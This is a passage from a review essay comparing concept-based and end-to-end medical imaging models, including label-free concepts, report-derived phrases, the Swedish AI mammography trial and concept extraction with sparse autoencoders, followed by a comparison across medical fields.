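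Nahiduzzaman and colleagues recommend consulting experts to collect priors, but they don't report doing so themselves. For two further image collections, they asked a language model for the frequencies. Their best models scored 79.9 on skin lesions and 84.3 on chest x-rays, compared with 85.9 and 88.2 for end-to-end networks.

### Letting a language model choose the concepts

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models*, did without the expert. They asked GPT-3, an early large language model, to list the features that matter for recognising each class, then deleted phrases that were too long, duplicated each other or nearly repeated a class name. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, then scored how well each phrase matched each training image. Next, they trained a layer on top of an existing network so that each of the layer's outputs rose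 and fell with CLIP's scores for one phrase, and they dropped phrases whose scores the layer could not reproduce. Finally, they fitted a linear model that uses only 25 to 35 concepts for each class.

This model correctly identified 74.3 per cent of bird photographs, compared with 76.7 per cent for the original network. It also worked on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million everyday photographs, using 4,505 concepts that would be impractical to label by hand. But Oikarinen and colleagues warn that the method works best where CLIP does, and may do worse on small collections that require specialist knowledge, such as medical ones. If such a collection has concept labels, they recommend using them in an ordinary bottleneck.

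When Hu and colleagues tried the label-free method on their medical collections, it correctly identified 42 per cent of blood cells and 55 per cent of skin lesions. Their own model, with concept labels on one image per class, reached 99 and 67 per cent. They attribute the label-free method's low scores to the small number of classes, which gave GPT-3 few names from which to generate useful concepts. CLIP may also have contributed. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues tested CLIP and three similar models on a fixed list of concepts, and the best F1 scores for recognising them were 41 on blood cells and 44 on skin lesions, even though two of the four models had been designed for biomedical images.

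An image–text model trained on the right kind of image can do much better than a general-purpose one. Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2025), in *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, used an image–text model to score the signs in a skin lesion, then gave the names of the detected signs to a language model and asked for a diagnosis. With general-purpose image–text models, the method usually missed melanomas. With ExpLICD, which other researchers had trained on skin images and diagnostic criteria, its balanced accuracy was higher than an ordinary concept bottleneck's on three collections, by 8, 1.5 and 5 per cent. Balanced accuracy here is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles classified correctly.

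Patrício and colleagues describe their method as training-free. They did no training themselves, but the method uses ExpLICD, which was trained. Replacing the language model with the stronger GPT-4 made no substantial difference, whereas replacing predicted signs with correct ones improved diagnosis on all three collections. The difficult step is therefore detecting the signs, and specialist training data matter for that step. The method makes corrections easy, because a doctor can delete "irregular border" from a sentence instead of editing a number.

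### Concepts from radiology reports

Radiologists' reports contain expert observations that hospitals have already paid for. Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, used a language model to extract 376,194 different phrases from reports on CT scans, and trained an image–text model on scans and reports from 38,317 patients. They then described each scan x as a weighted sum of phrases:

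h(x) = Σ_j s_j(x) e_j

The number s_j(x) measures how well phrase j matches the scan, and e_j is a list of numbers representing the phrase's meaning. No radiologist labelled anything for this purpose, but reports can be wrong or omit findings.

Wu and colleagues had the image–text model detect findings by comparing each scan with phrases such as "pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion". Its average AUC was 0.749 on 18 chest findings, slightly above an earlier model's 0.727, and 0.689 on chest scans from another institution. Results differed greatly by finding. The AUC was 0.86 for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and 0.85 for bowel obstruction. The model's score for consolidation also rose with the volume of affected lung, with a correlation of 0.58, but the correlations were only 0.17 for lung nodules and 0.19 for bronchiectasis (widened airways).

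They next trained simple linear models on h(x) to predict 221 diagnoses from patients' health records. The average AUC was 0.709, compared with 0.662 for the earlier model. To see what these predictions relied on, they measured which phrases were closest in direction to each diagnosis's weights. A phrase about calcium deposits in the aorta and coronary arteries was the closest match for 20 diagnoses, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depressive disorder. Calcified arteries become more common with age, as do many diagnoses, but they are not evidence of depression. Other top-ranked phrases described drains and stents, which are signs of treatment.

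Wu and colleagues then allowed each prediction to use only phrases that fitted rules set by clinicians. For the 86 diagnoses where this was possible, the typical model kept fewer than 0.5 per cent of the phrases, and the average AUC rose from 0.741 to 0.751. This strongly supports combining concepts that experts haven't labelled case by case with a little expert judgement, since the clinicians' rules made the predictions easier to justify without reducing accuracy. However, the audit compares directions across the whole model, and Wu and colleagues stress that it doesn't prove that any individual prediction relied on a shortcut.

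### Machine labels compared with expert labels

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, made the most direct comparison between machine-made and human concept labels. They gave three labelling models the same lists of concepts that people had used, so the test did not depend on a language model's ability to generate good concepts. The images showed celebrities' faces, birds and computer-generated shapes.

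On birds, 97 per cent of the concepts that the best labelling model reported were correct (its precision), and it found 90 per cent of those present (its recall). On faces, the best figures were 69 and 67 per cent. On the shapes, no model's precision was above 32 per cent, even though the concepts were as simple as colour and form. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial images looked too different from the models' training data. Medical images could cause the same problem.

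Poor concepts often did little harm to the final predictions. On faces, where the task was to predict the recorded gender, the bottleneck trained on human labels had an F1 score of 0.95, and every bottleneck trained on machine labels scored at least as high. But the AUCs for the concepts were only 0.32 to 0.51 with machine labels, compared with 0.75 with human labels. An AUC below 0.5 would ordinarily be worse than guessing, so the exact size of this gap is hard to interpret. A hospital that checked only the accuracy of diagnoses would not notice that the concepts were wrong.

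These results weaken the case for replacing experts but don't rule it out. None of the images were medical, and the labelling models were small even for 2025. Debole and colleagues expected that larger models might do better, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable. Human labels were also not better on every measure, since on birds the model trained on them had more leakage than those trained on machine labels. The study does establish that developers need some expert labels to test machine-made concepts, even if they use none for training.

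### Which findings still need an expert

Expert labels are most needed for subtle signs that decide the diagnosis. On current evidence, these include irregular dots and globules in a skin lesion, and probably the exact margin of a breast mass. An expert should also check scores for small or localised findings, such as lung nodules, before anyone uses them to judge how extensive a disease is. Large findings that affect much of a scan, and features that hardly vary within a type of blood cell, are better candidates for labelling without an expert reviewing every case. Hu and colleagues' results on skin lesions suggest that labelling a few dozen well-chosen images may be a better use of a specialist's day than estimating frequencies.

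Experts may also be needed to choose among concepts. *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes a method that generates many sets of concepts that predict an outcome well, then selects a few that differ as much as possible and offers them to an expert. If the expert accepts one concept, the program can look for others that complement it. On intensive care records, the method recovered four of five predefined concepts (abnormal heart rate, temperature, breathing rate and oxygen level) but missed abnormal blood pressure. This was an easy test, because the researchers had defined each concept as crossing a threshold on a recorded measurement, and the outcome as crossing at least two of those thresholds. No expert took part, so we don't know whether doctors would recognise good concepts among the proposals.

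In *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) gave clinical notes to an AI agent, a language model that can also run statistical software. The agent proposed yes-or-no questions, answered them for each patient and kept the most predictive ones. A team of clinicians and data scientists then reviewed the results for one or two hours, changed the instructions and started another round.

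In the first round, the agent predicted which children with head injuries had a brain injury with an AUC of 0.92. One of its five questions was whether the child had a brain bleed, which doctors usually learn only from the scan that the model was supposed to help them decide whether to order. The team found that half of the children marked as having a bleed had come from other hospitals and already had a diagnosis or scan. Another question was whether the note mentioned a standard coma scale, which depends more on how the doctor writes notes than on the child's condition. The first model's AUC fell to 0.88 on data that excluded children whose results were already known.

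After four rounds the AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.75 for an established clinical rule applied to the same notes. The team had also noticed that the model worked much worse at one of the two hospital campuses. Giving both campuses equal weight raised the AUC there from 0.71 to 0.86. In a second project, on kidney injury after surgery, the agent at first considered only the patients' characteristics. When the team told it to consider the type of operation too, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.70. Labelling more cases would not have revealed any of these problems, because each concerned which questions to ask or which patients to include.

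## The case for training without concepts and checking afterwards

The methods described so far all require work from experts, who supply labels, rules or frequencies, or spend an hour reviewing a list of questions. Some researchers think this effort is misplaced. They would train a network on outcomes alone and test whether patients do better when doctors use it, without requiring an explanation of how it works. Others also prefer to train without concepts but want to know what the network has learned, so they search it for concepts afterwards.

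### Treatments that nobody could explain

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and no one is yet certain why lithium stabilises mood. They used both drugs because patients improved. But convincing explanations have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was false.

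Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls the position that follows from such cases the Validation View. On this view, a clinician is justified in using a black-box system's output if the system has passed the safety and reliability tests that apply to drugs and devices. Holm disagrees, but quotes one of the view's best-known statements, a 2021 article by Ghassemi and colleagues. They want developers to test systems on as many different populations as possible, and to show that patients' health improves and that marginalised groups do not fare disproportionately badly. A system that passes does not also have to explain each prediction.

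The same reasoning applies to concepts. A list of signs is a theory about how to recognise a disease, and a network that can use only those signs inherits any mistakes in the theory. Lower accuracy can also harm patients. If a screening programme examines 500 women with cancer, an interpretable model whose sensitivity is five percentage points lower than a black box's will miss 25 more cancers. Hatherley, who defends interpretable models, notes that several authors have called the preference for them a possible "lethal prejudice".

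Supporters of black boxes also defend the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. They argue that it was right about who would die under ordinary care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide whom to send home. On this view, regulators should approve a model only for the decision it was tested for, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. This is a fair answer, but someone first has to notice that the two uses differ. A doctor who could read the model's rule about asthma would notice immediately, while a trial might reveal the problem only after patients had died.

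Ghassemi and colleagues also distrust heat maps, because clinicians tend to assume that the network saw what they would have seen. Rudin shares this distrust but concludes that doctors should use readable models, whereas Ghassemi and colleagues want doctors to rely on testing. Holm replies that a simplified account can still explain something, as the ideal gas law does for real gases, but he accepts that explanations of networks do not yet meet that standard.

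### The Swedish mammography trial

The best recent evidence for judging medical AI by its results comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

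| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists with AI detected a larger share of cancers and raised no more false alarms. An interval cancer is one that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The rate of these cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20 per cent higher with AI. The results met that standard but did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

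Most of the improvement came from extra cancers found at screening. With about 53,000 women in each group, the published rates imply that screening detected roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it. The number of interval cancers, which surfaced later, changed little (82 with AI and 93 without). Some of the extra cancers might have become dangerous after the trial's follow-up ended, in which case finding them early was valuable, but others might never have caused harm. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75, compared with 89), which is encouraging, but these results do not show whether screening with AI prevented deaths.

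### What the software shows radiologists

The trial would be direct evidence for training without concepts if its software, Transpara 1.7.0 from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, had learned only from whole mammograms and diagnoses, but the design is more complicated. Innolitics' *Transpara 1.7.0* (2021) reproduces the company's summary for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which lists the training examples as biopsy-proven cancers, benign abnormalities and normal tissue. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports a training set of more than 200,000 mammograms, including over 10,000 with biopsy-proven cancer, and notes that the company keeps the details secret.

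The software marks two kinds of suspicious finding, calcifications (calcium deposits) and soft-tissue lesions such as masses. It scores how suspicious each marked region is and gives the whole examination a score from 1 to 10. *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* describes the previous version, in which separate modules detected the two kinds of finding and marked them with different shapes. According to the FDA summary, version 1.7.0 has the same overall design.

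Radiologists can name and recognise calcifications and masses, so the developers did build some expert knowledge into the system. But it is not a concept bottleneck as Koh and colleagues described it. The software shows a radiologist where a suspicious mass is and gives it a score, but does not show whether a spiculated margin or something else raised that score.

The trial is therefore strong evidence that doctors can benefit from a system whose reasoning they can follow only in part. It does not show that training without concepts works better than training with them, because it did not compare the system with one that named more signs or one that named none. Blackman, reviewing both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks explanations. The case against autonomous systems does not apply to the Swedish trial,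 because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

### Finding concepts in a trained network

Even someone who would not show explanations to doctors may want developers to use them. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which reports on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit AI systems for flaws and biases. To do this, developers need to find out what a network has learned without knowing in advance what to look for. Probes are of limited use here because they test only for concepts that someone has already named.

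In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) build a bottleneck from concepts found in an ordinary trained network. They argue that concepts chosen beforehand may not predict the outcome well, or may not be visible in the images. They also think people could learn from the concepts that networks discover, and cite a study in which researchers extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

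One of their tests used about 10,000 training images of skin lesions of seven types. They first trained a network end-to-end to identify the type. Its last layer before the answer turns each image into a list of 2,048 numbers, called a. A single number in this list may respond to several unrelated features, so they trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list in terms of separate features:

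h = ReLU(W_E(a − b) + b_E)

â = W_D h + b

The W's and b's are adjustable numbers, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The list h is the rewritten version, and â is an attempt to recover the original from it. Training minimises:

‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of the values in h)

The first term penalises lost information. The second pushes most values in h to zero, so each image activates only a few features. For skin lesions, h had 512 values, about 17 of which were above zero for an average image. The researchers then discarded features that were rarely active. When they passed the recovered lists through the rest of the original network, it kept about 97 per cent of its balanced accuracy across the seven types.

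To name each feature, the researchers gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, ten images that strongly activated the feature, with the relevant areas highlighted, and ten that did not activate it. GPT-4.1 then proposed a short description. After merging near-duplicates, the researchers had 73 named concepts for skin lesions.

De Santis and colleagues trained a new bottleneck layer to predict the named concepts, rather than using the original features, because a name might not describe its feature accurately. To get training labels, they had GPT-4.1 judge whether each concept was present in up to about 1,000 images, half of which activated the original feature. They then trained a linear model to predict the lesion type from the new layer. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or $12 for all 73.

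### Accuracy with five concepts

A model that uses dozens of concepts for every decision is hard to interpret and allows more leakage. De Santis and colleagues therefore count the fewest concepts that together account for at least 95 per cent of a prediction. Each concept's contribution is the size of its score multiplied by its weight. If the contributions are 5, 3, 1.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the count is three, because the three largest make up 9.6 of the total of 10. They average this count over all images and classes, and adjust the linear model until the average reaches a chosen value.

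The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The third row averages the results for six such values, from 5 to 30.

| Model | Skin lesions | Skin lesions, balanced | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 79.4 | 75.4 | 76.7 |
| Extracted concepts, about five per decision | 72.8 | 70.1 | 73.7 |
| Extracted concepts, average of six settings | 75.5 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| Label-free method, about five per decision | 61.4 | 64.3 | 58.1 |

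With about five concepts per decision, the extracted concepts did much better than those from Oikarinen and colleagues' label-free method. De Santis and colleagues found that language models' lists of concepts for skin lesions included "warm to the touch", which a photograph can't show. Some of the advantage may come from better labels rather than better concepts, since De Santis and colleagues' method relies on GPT-4.1 and the label-free method relies on CLIP.

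On skin lesions, the new model was still more than six points less accurate than the original network, so anyone who values accuracy most would keep the original. Allowing more concepts reduces this loss but makes the names less meaningful. On birds, a model using ten or more concepts per decision did about as well with random words as with the original concept names, after the researchers had GPT-4.1 label the images again using the random words.

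In one case, the network misdiagnosed a lesion as a basal cell carcinoma because it had wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis. Some minor concepts that the network used to recognise moles had names that referred to skin tone. De Santis and colleagues suspect that the highlighting on the images led GPT-4.1 to choose the wrong names. But the network might really have used skin tone, and a hospital would want to know that before relying on the network. The names alone can't show which explanation is right.

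The researchers had no expert labels for the skin concepts, so they could check the concept predictions only against GPT-4.1's own labels, which gave an average AUC of 0.81. On birds, where people had labelled the concepts, GPT-4.1's labels matched the human ones 69 per cent of the time when it was given 25 images at once and 74 per cent when it was given one at a time. The human labels came from non-experts and contain many errors, so these figures probably understate GPT-4.1's accuracy. Newer models may do better.

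### What a trial leaves open

A trial's result applies most directly to the kind of patients it enrolled and the software it tested. The Swedish trial enrolled women of screening age, with a median age of about 54. Networks can also be sensitive to changes that would not affect a drug. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 5,478 prostate MRI scans from 13 European centres, in which the models' AUC fell by 0.05 on average when the scanner manufacturer or scanning protocol changed. Software updates can also change the algorithm. Version 1.7.0 of Transpara used different algorithms from version 1.6.0, and researchers who later used version 1.7.3 in Germany could rely only on the manufacturer's statement that its algorithm matched the one in the Swedish trial.

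Supporters of the Validation View can answer that developers should run more trials, as Ghassemi and colleagues ask. But developers often do much less. Genin and Grote, in *Randomised Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, observe that most studies used old data outside the clinic and tended to measure substitutes for the outcomes that matter to patients. The FDA cleared Transpara 1.7.0 in June 2021 based on tests of the software alone, years before the Swedish results appeared. A hospital that accepts black boxes because trials can validate them should therefore check whether anyone has run the trial.

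Even a good trial reports only averages. In the Swedish AI group, screening still missed about one cancer in five, and about 800 women without cancer had a false alarm. A radiologist can't tell from the trial whether a particular mark is one of the mistakes. Drug trials have the same limitation, but a doctor can often see that a drug isn't working and stop it, whereas a missed cancer may go unnoticed for years. Named concepts would give the radiologist something else to check, although *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

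Patients may need reasons too. Holm takes up the example of a system that recommends a double mastectomy for a woman. Her doctor can tell her that the system is usually right, but not why it recommends this operation over the alternatives, so they can't properly weigh its advice against what matters to her. Holm accepts that validation may be enough for some decisions, but not for those that doctor and patient should make together. This is a good objection to using a black box to choose treatments, but a weaker one for screening, where a radiologist decides whether a woman needs further tests and the reasons for treatment come later, from the biopsy.

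Extracting concepts after training would help in such a conversation only if they were the ones the doctor needed. The method finds whatever concepts the network used, which is ideal for an audit. But a dermatologist may want to know about irregular dots and globules, and the method can't extract that concept if the network never learned to separate them from other features. A bottleneck model built on her list of concepts would at least be trained to detect them.

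### Evidence that would change minds

Supporters of black boxes should change their minds if a randomised trial found that patients did better when their doctors used a concept-based model rather than an equally accurate end-to-end one. They should also reconsider if end-to-end models that had passed trials kept failing at new hospitals because they relied on shortcuts that a concept-based version avoided.

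The case for training with concepts would be weaker if end-to-end models performed consistently across many hospitals, and if adding concepts lowered accuracy without helping doctors catch mistakes. To test methods that extract concepts after training, researchers could plant a shortcut in the training images, such as a trace left by a scanner, and ask a second team to find it without telling them what it was. If the team found such shortcuts reliably, and dermatologists who had not seen the proposed names described the extracted concepts in similar terms, researchers would have much less reason to label concepts before training.

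## Which medical fields have concepts worth teaching

Concept-based models suit some branches of medicine much better than others. Radiologists who read breast scans use a standard vocabulary every day, but nobody has a list of signs that determines which patients will die in intensive care.

### What makes a field suitable

The first requirement is a vocabulary that specialists already agree on. Without one, two doctors may label different things as "irregular" borders, and a third who sees the word in the network's output won't know which meaning the network learned. It also helps if the labels already exist. Radiology reports and health records contain labels from routine care, but the labels for knees and lung nodules came from research projects that few hospitals could repeat.

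Concepts reduced the data needed for knee x-rays, which suggests they should help most where training cases are few. But a small collection also contains few examples of each sign, so the network may learn the signs badly.

The concepts should also partly define the outcome. If they have little to do with it, a strict bottleneck will lose accuracy. If they define it completely, a doctor who has read the signs already knows the outcome, so the network saves her time but adds no knowledge. The concepts almost completely define the grade of a knee x-ray, which is why a bottleneck did not reduce accuracy there.

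When unexplained errors have serious consequences, labelling concepts is worth paying for, and a small loss of accuracy is perhaps worth accepting. This differs from the other reasons for using a concept-based model because it doesn't make the model any more accurate.

### Breast ultrasound

Breast ultrasound meets most of these conditions. BI-RADS gives radiologists standard terms for the shape, margin and brightness of a mass, and for the tissue behind it, which may lie in a dark shadow or look unusually bright. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models for Trustworthy Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Tonmoy, Che and colleagues, 2026) turns these descriptions into 16 yes-or-no concepts. It uses BrEaST, a public collection of images with BI-RADS descriptions and an outline of each mass.

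Their plain strict bottleneck distinguished malignant from benign masses with an AUC of 0.869, compared with 0.874 for an end-to-end network. The researchers trained and tested each model on five different divisions of the data. The AUCs typically varied by 0.02 to 0.04 between divisions, so the 0.005 difference doesn't show that either model is better.

A third model used the outlines as extra expert knowledge. For each concept, the network scores every cell of a 14 × 14 grid laid over the image, and training penalises high scores in the wrong place. One part of the penalty is:

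1 − (sum of scores inside the expected zone ÷ sum of all scores)

For shape, margin and brightness, the expected zone is the mass itself. For shadows and brightening behind the mass, it is a band just below the mass. In the plain bottleneck, only 15 per cent of the scores for shape, margin and brightness fell inside the mass, which would give a penalty of 0.85. Training with the penalty raised this share to 82 per cent, and the AUC rose to 0.892.

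Tonmoy and colleagues take this as a sign that the outlines improve diagnosis as well as explanation, but their stress test makes the diagnostic gain doubtful. When they shrank the training outlines slightly, the AUC fell to 0.853, lower than the plain bottleneck's, but when they shrank them further, it recovered to 0.878. Small errors in the outlines should not do more harm than large ones, so differences of this size are probably noise.

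Wang, Hou and Chen found a similarly small accuracy gap of 0.4 percentage points on their 254 breast ultrasounds. Even if every image were used once for testing, each model's accuracy would have a margin of error of about five points. Neither study can rule out a gap large enough to matter to patients.

Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026) used a larger dataset of 1,875 ultrasound images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses and labels for 15 BI-RADS concepts. Their concept-based model reached an AUC of 0.942 on ultrasound but only 0.840 on mammograms. BI-RADS covers mammograms too, so having a good vocabulary does not guarantee that a model will perform well.

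### Lung nodules on CT

Radiologists describe lung nodules in similarly standard terms. In LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of CT scans, they scored each nodule on eight properties: subtlety, roundness, margin sharpness, lobulation, spiculation, texture, internal structure and calcification. They also rated how likely it was to be malignant, from 1 to 5.

*Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* (Ali, Iftikhar and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on all eight properties but also lets image features influence the malignancy prediction directly. The network reached an AUC of 0.944 on 158 test nodules. To find out what the concepts contributed, the researchers trained versions with parts removed and compared them on separate validation patients. A version using only image features did about as well as the full model, and one using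 only the concepts was somewhat weaker on several measures.

The trained model made almost no use of its concepts. When Ali and colleagues changed the predicted concepts and kept the image features the same, no diagnosis changed. But training without the concept labels made the model worse. The labels seem to have helped the network learn better image features, much as such labels helped the knee model that learned the signs only as a side task.

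A strict bottleneck would at least have to use the concepts, and it need not lose much accuracy here. On 2,635 nodules, Wang, Hou and Chen's bottleneck model was half a point less accurate than their end-to-end network.

The weak point of LIDC-IDRI is its outcome. In Ali and colleagues' study, a nodule counts as "malignant" if radiologists gave it an average rating of 4 or more, whether or not a biopsy found cancer. The same radiologists also scored spiculation, and they presumably considered it when rating malignancy. The eight concepts will therefore look more complete than they would if the outcome were cancer itself.

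Ali and colleagues also left out nodules with intermediate ratings, 1,558 of the 2,664 in the collection. Radiologists would most want help with these nodules. When the researchers ran the finished model on them, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.34 with the radiologists' average ratings.

### Skin lesions

Dermatology's seven-point checklist is already a concept bottleneck, worked by hand. It gives two points each for an atypical pigment network, a blue-white veil and atypical blood vessels, and one point each for irregular streaks, irregular dots or globules, irregular blotches, and areas where the lesion has regressed. A total of three or more suggests melanoma. A pathologist makes the diagnosis from a tissue sample, so the checklist does not define melanoma.

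Results disagree more in dermatology than in any other field. Wang, Hou and Chen's strict bottleneck was 0.6 points less accurate than their end-to-end network on 827 images of moles and melanomas, and 0.9 points more accurate on 3,230 images of other skin conditions. But on Nahiduzzaman and colleagues' 200 images, a strict bottleneck trained on expert labels had an F1 score 18 points lower than an end-to-end network.

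Missing concepts can't account for most of that gap, because the model that chose its concepts one at a time used the same expert labels and came within five points of the end-to-end network. Poor detection of some signs is a more likely cause. With only 200 images, the network had few examples from which to learn what irregular dots look like. More labelled images would probably improve the skin results more than a longer list of signs would.

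### Chest x-rays

Chest x-rays have the most labels from routine care, because a radiologist writes a report on nearly every one. Rafferty and colleagues began their model's concept list with lung cancer alone, and *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025) describes its extension to several lung diseases. They worked with a radiologist to reduce the list to 11 findings.

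Some of the 11 concepts are closer to conclusions than findings. A radiologist can see a "mass" or an "enlarged heart", but she infers "infection" from what she sees, and that is nearly the same conclusion as pneumonia, one of the outcomes. "Pleural disease" similarly overlaps with pleural effusion. A concept that partly restates the diagnosis makes the concept set look more complete but gives a doctor little to check in the image.

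The bottleneck's effect on accuracy is also hard to judge. Even Rafferty and colleagues' plain concept model beat their end-to-end network, but both models started from the same kind of network and the same images, so a well-trained end-to-end network should have been able to find the same information. Theirs evidently did not, so the comparison doesn't show how a bottleneck would fare against a strong end-to-end network. By contrast, on another set of chest x-rays, Nahiduzzaman and colleagues' best concept-based model, which had no expert labels on individual images, scored about four points below an end-to-end network.

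Rafferty and colleagues did find a benefit in calibration, which is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 70 per cent chance of pneumonia, about 70 of them have it. The average difference between predicted and actual frequencies was 3.8 percentage points for the end-to-end network, 2.5 for the plain concept model and 0.8 for the concept model that used the radiologist's table of links. Calibration matters to a doctor who must combine the prediction with what she knows about the patient.

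Textbook knowledge about chest x-rays is also less specific to particular diseases than it looks. *Towards Multi-dimensional Explanation Alignment for Medical Classification* (Hu, Lai and colleagues) illustrates its method with the rule that an x-ray shows COVID if it has ground-glass opacities (hazy grey areas) and no lobar consolidation. Many other lung diseases can produce the same combination.

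### Knee pain

The same concepts can be nearly complete for one outcome and badly incomplete for another. The clearest evidence is a 2021 *Nature Medicine* study of knee pain, which used the same patients and x-rays as Koh and colleagues but a different outcome, the pain patients reported. The pain scale ran from 0 (extreme) to 100 (none).

The researchers wanted to explain why Black patients scored 10.6 points worse on average than the other patients, nearly all of whom were white. Black patients' knees might have been more damaged, or something outside the knee, such as stress, might have made the same damage more painful. The usual way to separate these explanations is to compare patients with the same Kellgren–Lawrence grade. This reduced the gap only to 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9 per cent of it (95 per cent confidence interval 3 to 16). Anyone who trusted the grade as a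 measure of damage would have concluded that most of the gap came from causes outside the knee.

The researchers then trained a network on x-rays to predict the pain that patients reported. When they compared patients with the same predicted pain, the gap fell to 6.1 points. The network's prediction therefore accounted for 43 per cent of the gap (33 to 56), nearly five times as much as the grade. It also accounted for 32 per cent of the gap between patients with lower and higher incomes, compared with 16 per cent for the grade, and 30 per cent of the gap between those with and without a college degree, compared with 8 per cent for the grade.

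This network did learn the radiologists' concepts. Its training minimised:

(pain − predicted pain)² + λ × Σ_j (sign j − predicted sign j)²

The signs were the grade and 18 other features that radiologists had scored. They guided what the network learned, but it did not have to base its prediction of pain on them.

Several checks suggest that the network used information missing from the radiologists' readings. The grade and the 18 signs together explained 73 per cent of the variation in its scores, but adjusting for all of them hardly changed the relationship between score and pain. The scores still predicted pain better than the grade did after the researchers reduced them to five levels, so a finer scale alone does not explain the network's advantage. Among the 22 per cent of observations with an MRI scan, the score explained 20 per cent of the variation in pain, and standard MRI readings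 explained 14 per cent.

One way the researchers tested whether the network had learned to recognise a patient's race and predict more pain for Black patients was to retrain it without any Black patients, which left it almost no opportunity to learn such a link. It still reduced the racial gap 2.3 times as much as the grade did, while networks trained on equally large but diverse sets of patients reduced it 4.9 times as much as the grade. These results suggest that some painful changes are visible on x-rays, and that a network learns them better when its training data include more of the people who have them. The Kellgren–Lawrence scale was developed in the 1950s with white British patients.

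Some of the missing information may be familiar signs that nobody scored, so the result doesn't show that the network discovered an unnamed sign. Like Koh and colleagues, the researchers had entered zero for most signs in people who never reached grade 2. If such a person had a faint bone spur, the network could detect it in the image even though it was recorded as absent. Capturing such signs would require more labels, not new concepts. The researchers could not determine which features the network used.

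The x-ray is also a weak predictor of any one person's pain. The grade explained 10 per cent of the variation in pain between knees, and the network explained 16 per cent. But even this difference could affect treatment. If surgeons considered a knee replacement for patients with severe pain and a high grade, 11 per cent of Black patients' knees would qualify. Using the network's score instead of the grade, while classing the same total number of knees as severe, would raise that to 22 per cent. The researchers call this analysis speculative because they did not observe surgeons' decisions.

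This is a serious problem for the argument that concepts make errors easier to catch. A doctor could check every sign in a strict bottleneck, find them all correct, and still underestimate the damage in a Black patient's knee, because the error would be in the choice of signs.

### Intensive care and health records

Health records already contain named concepts, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, for every patient, so no image-recognition network is needed to find them. A simple model can use these concepts directly, as Rudin recommends, and the hard part is choosing which ones to include.

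For some outcomes, the risk factors doctors list predict much less well than the full medical records. When Wang, Oh and colleagues predicted *C. difficile* infections, the AUC was 0.17 lower with the known risk factors alone than with the best model that used the full records. Shortcuts may explain part of that gap, but it is by far the largest on this measure in any of these fields. Unlike a knee's grade, which is defined by its signs, the infection is not defined by its risk factors, and many of them may never have appeared in the medical literature.

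A short list of concepts can be more useful if the network is allowed to add its own. Li and colleagues' heart failure model performed nearly as well as an end-to-end network with only three named conditions, but much of its reasoning then relied on the unnamed patient groups it had added.

Intensive care meets the conditions that labels are routine and errors have serious consequences. But its measurements can also mislead when they don't mean what their names suggest, as happened with the coma scores of patients on breathing tubes in Gennatas and colleagues' data.

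### Birds

Bird identification is a useful comparison from outside medicine because birders have a detailed vocabulary for beaks, wings and plumage, which researchers have tested on thousands of real photographs. Training cases are scarce, with about 59 photographs for each of 200 species. The concepts also come close to defining the outcome, since field guides use the same features to tell species apart. Only the last condition is not met, because misidentifying a bird does no harm.

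Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same 112 concept labels. The labels therefore ignore differences in plumage between males and females, but the full set is enough to identify the species, which makes it complete by construction. Even with a complete set, a network can still misidentify birds if it doesn't detect the concepts reliably. A strict bottleneck misidentified 2 to 7 percentage points more photographs than an end-to-end network, depending on the training method.

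Sharing one set of labels across a species is a tolerable approximation. In medicine, though, two patients with the same grade of arthritis can have different signs, and a doctor needs to know which ones her patient has.

### The fields compared

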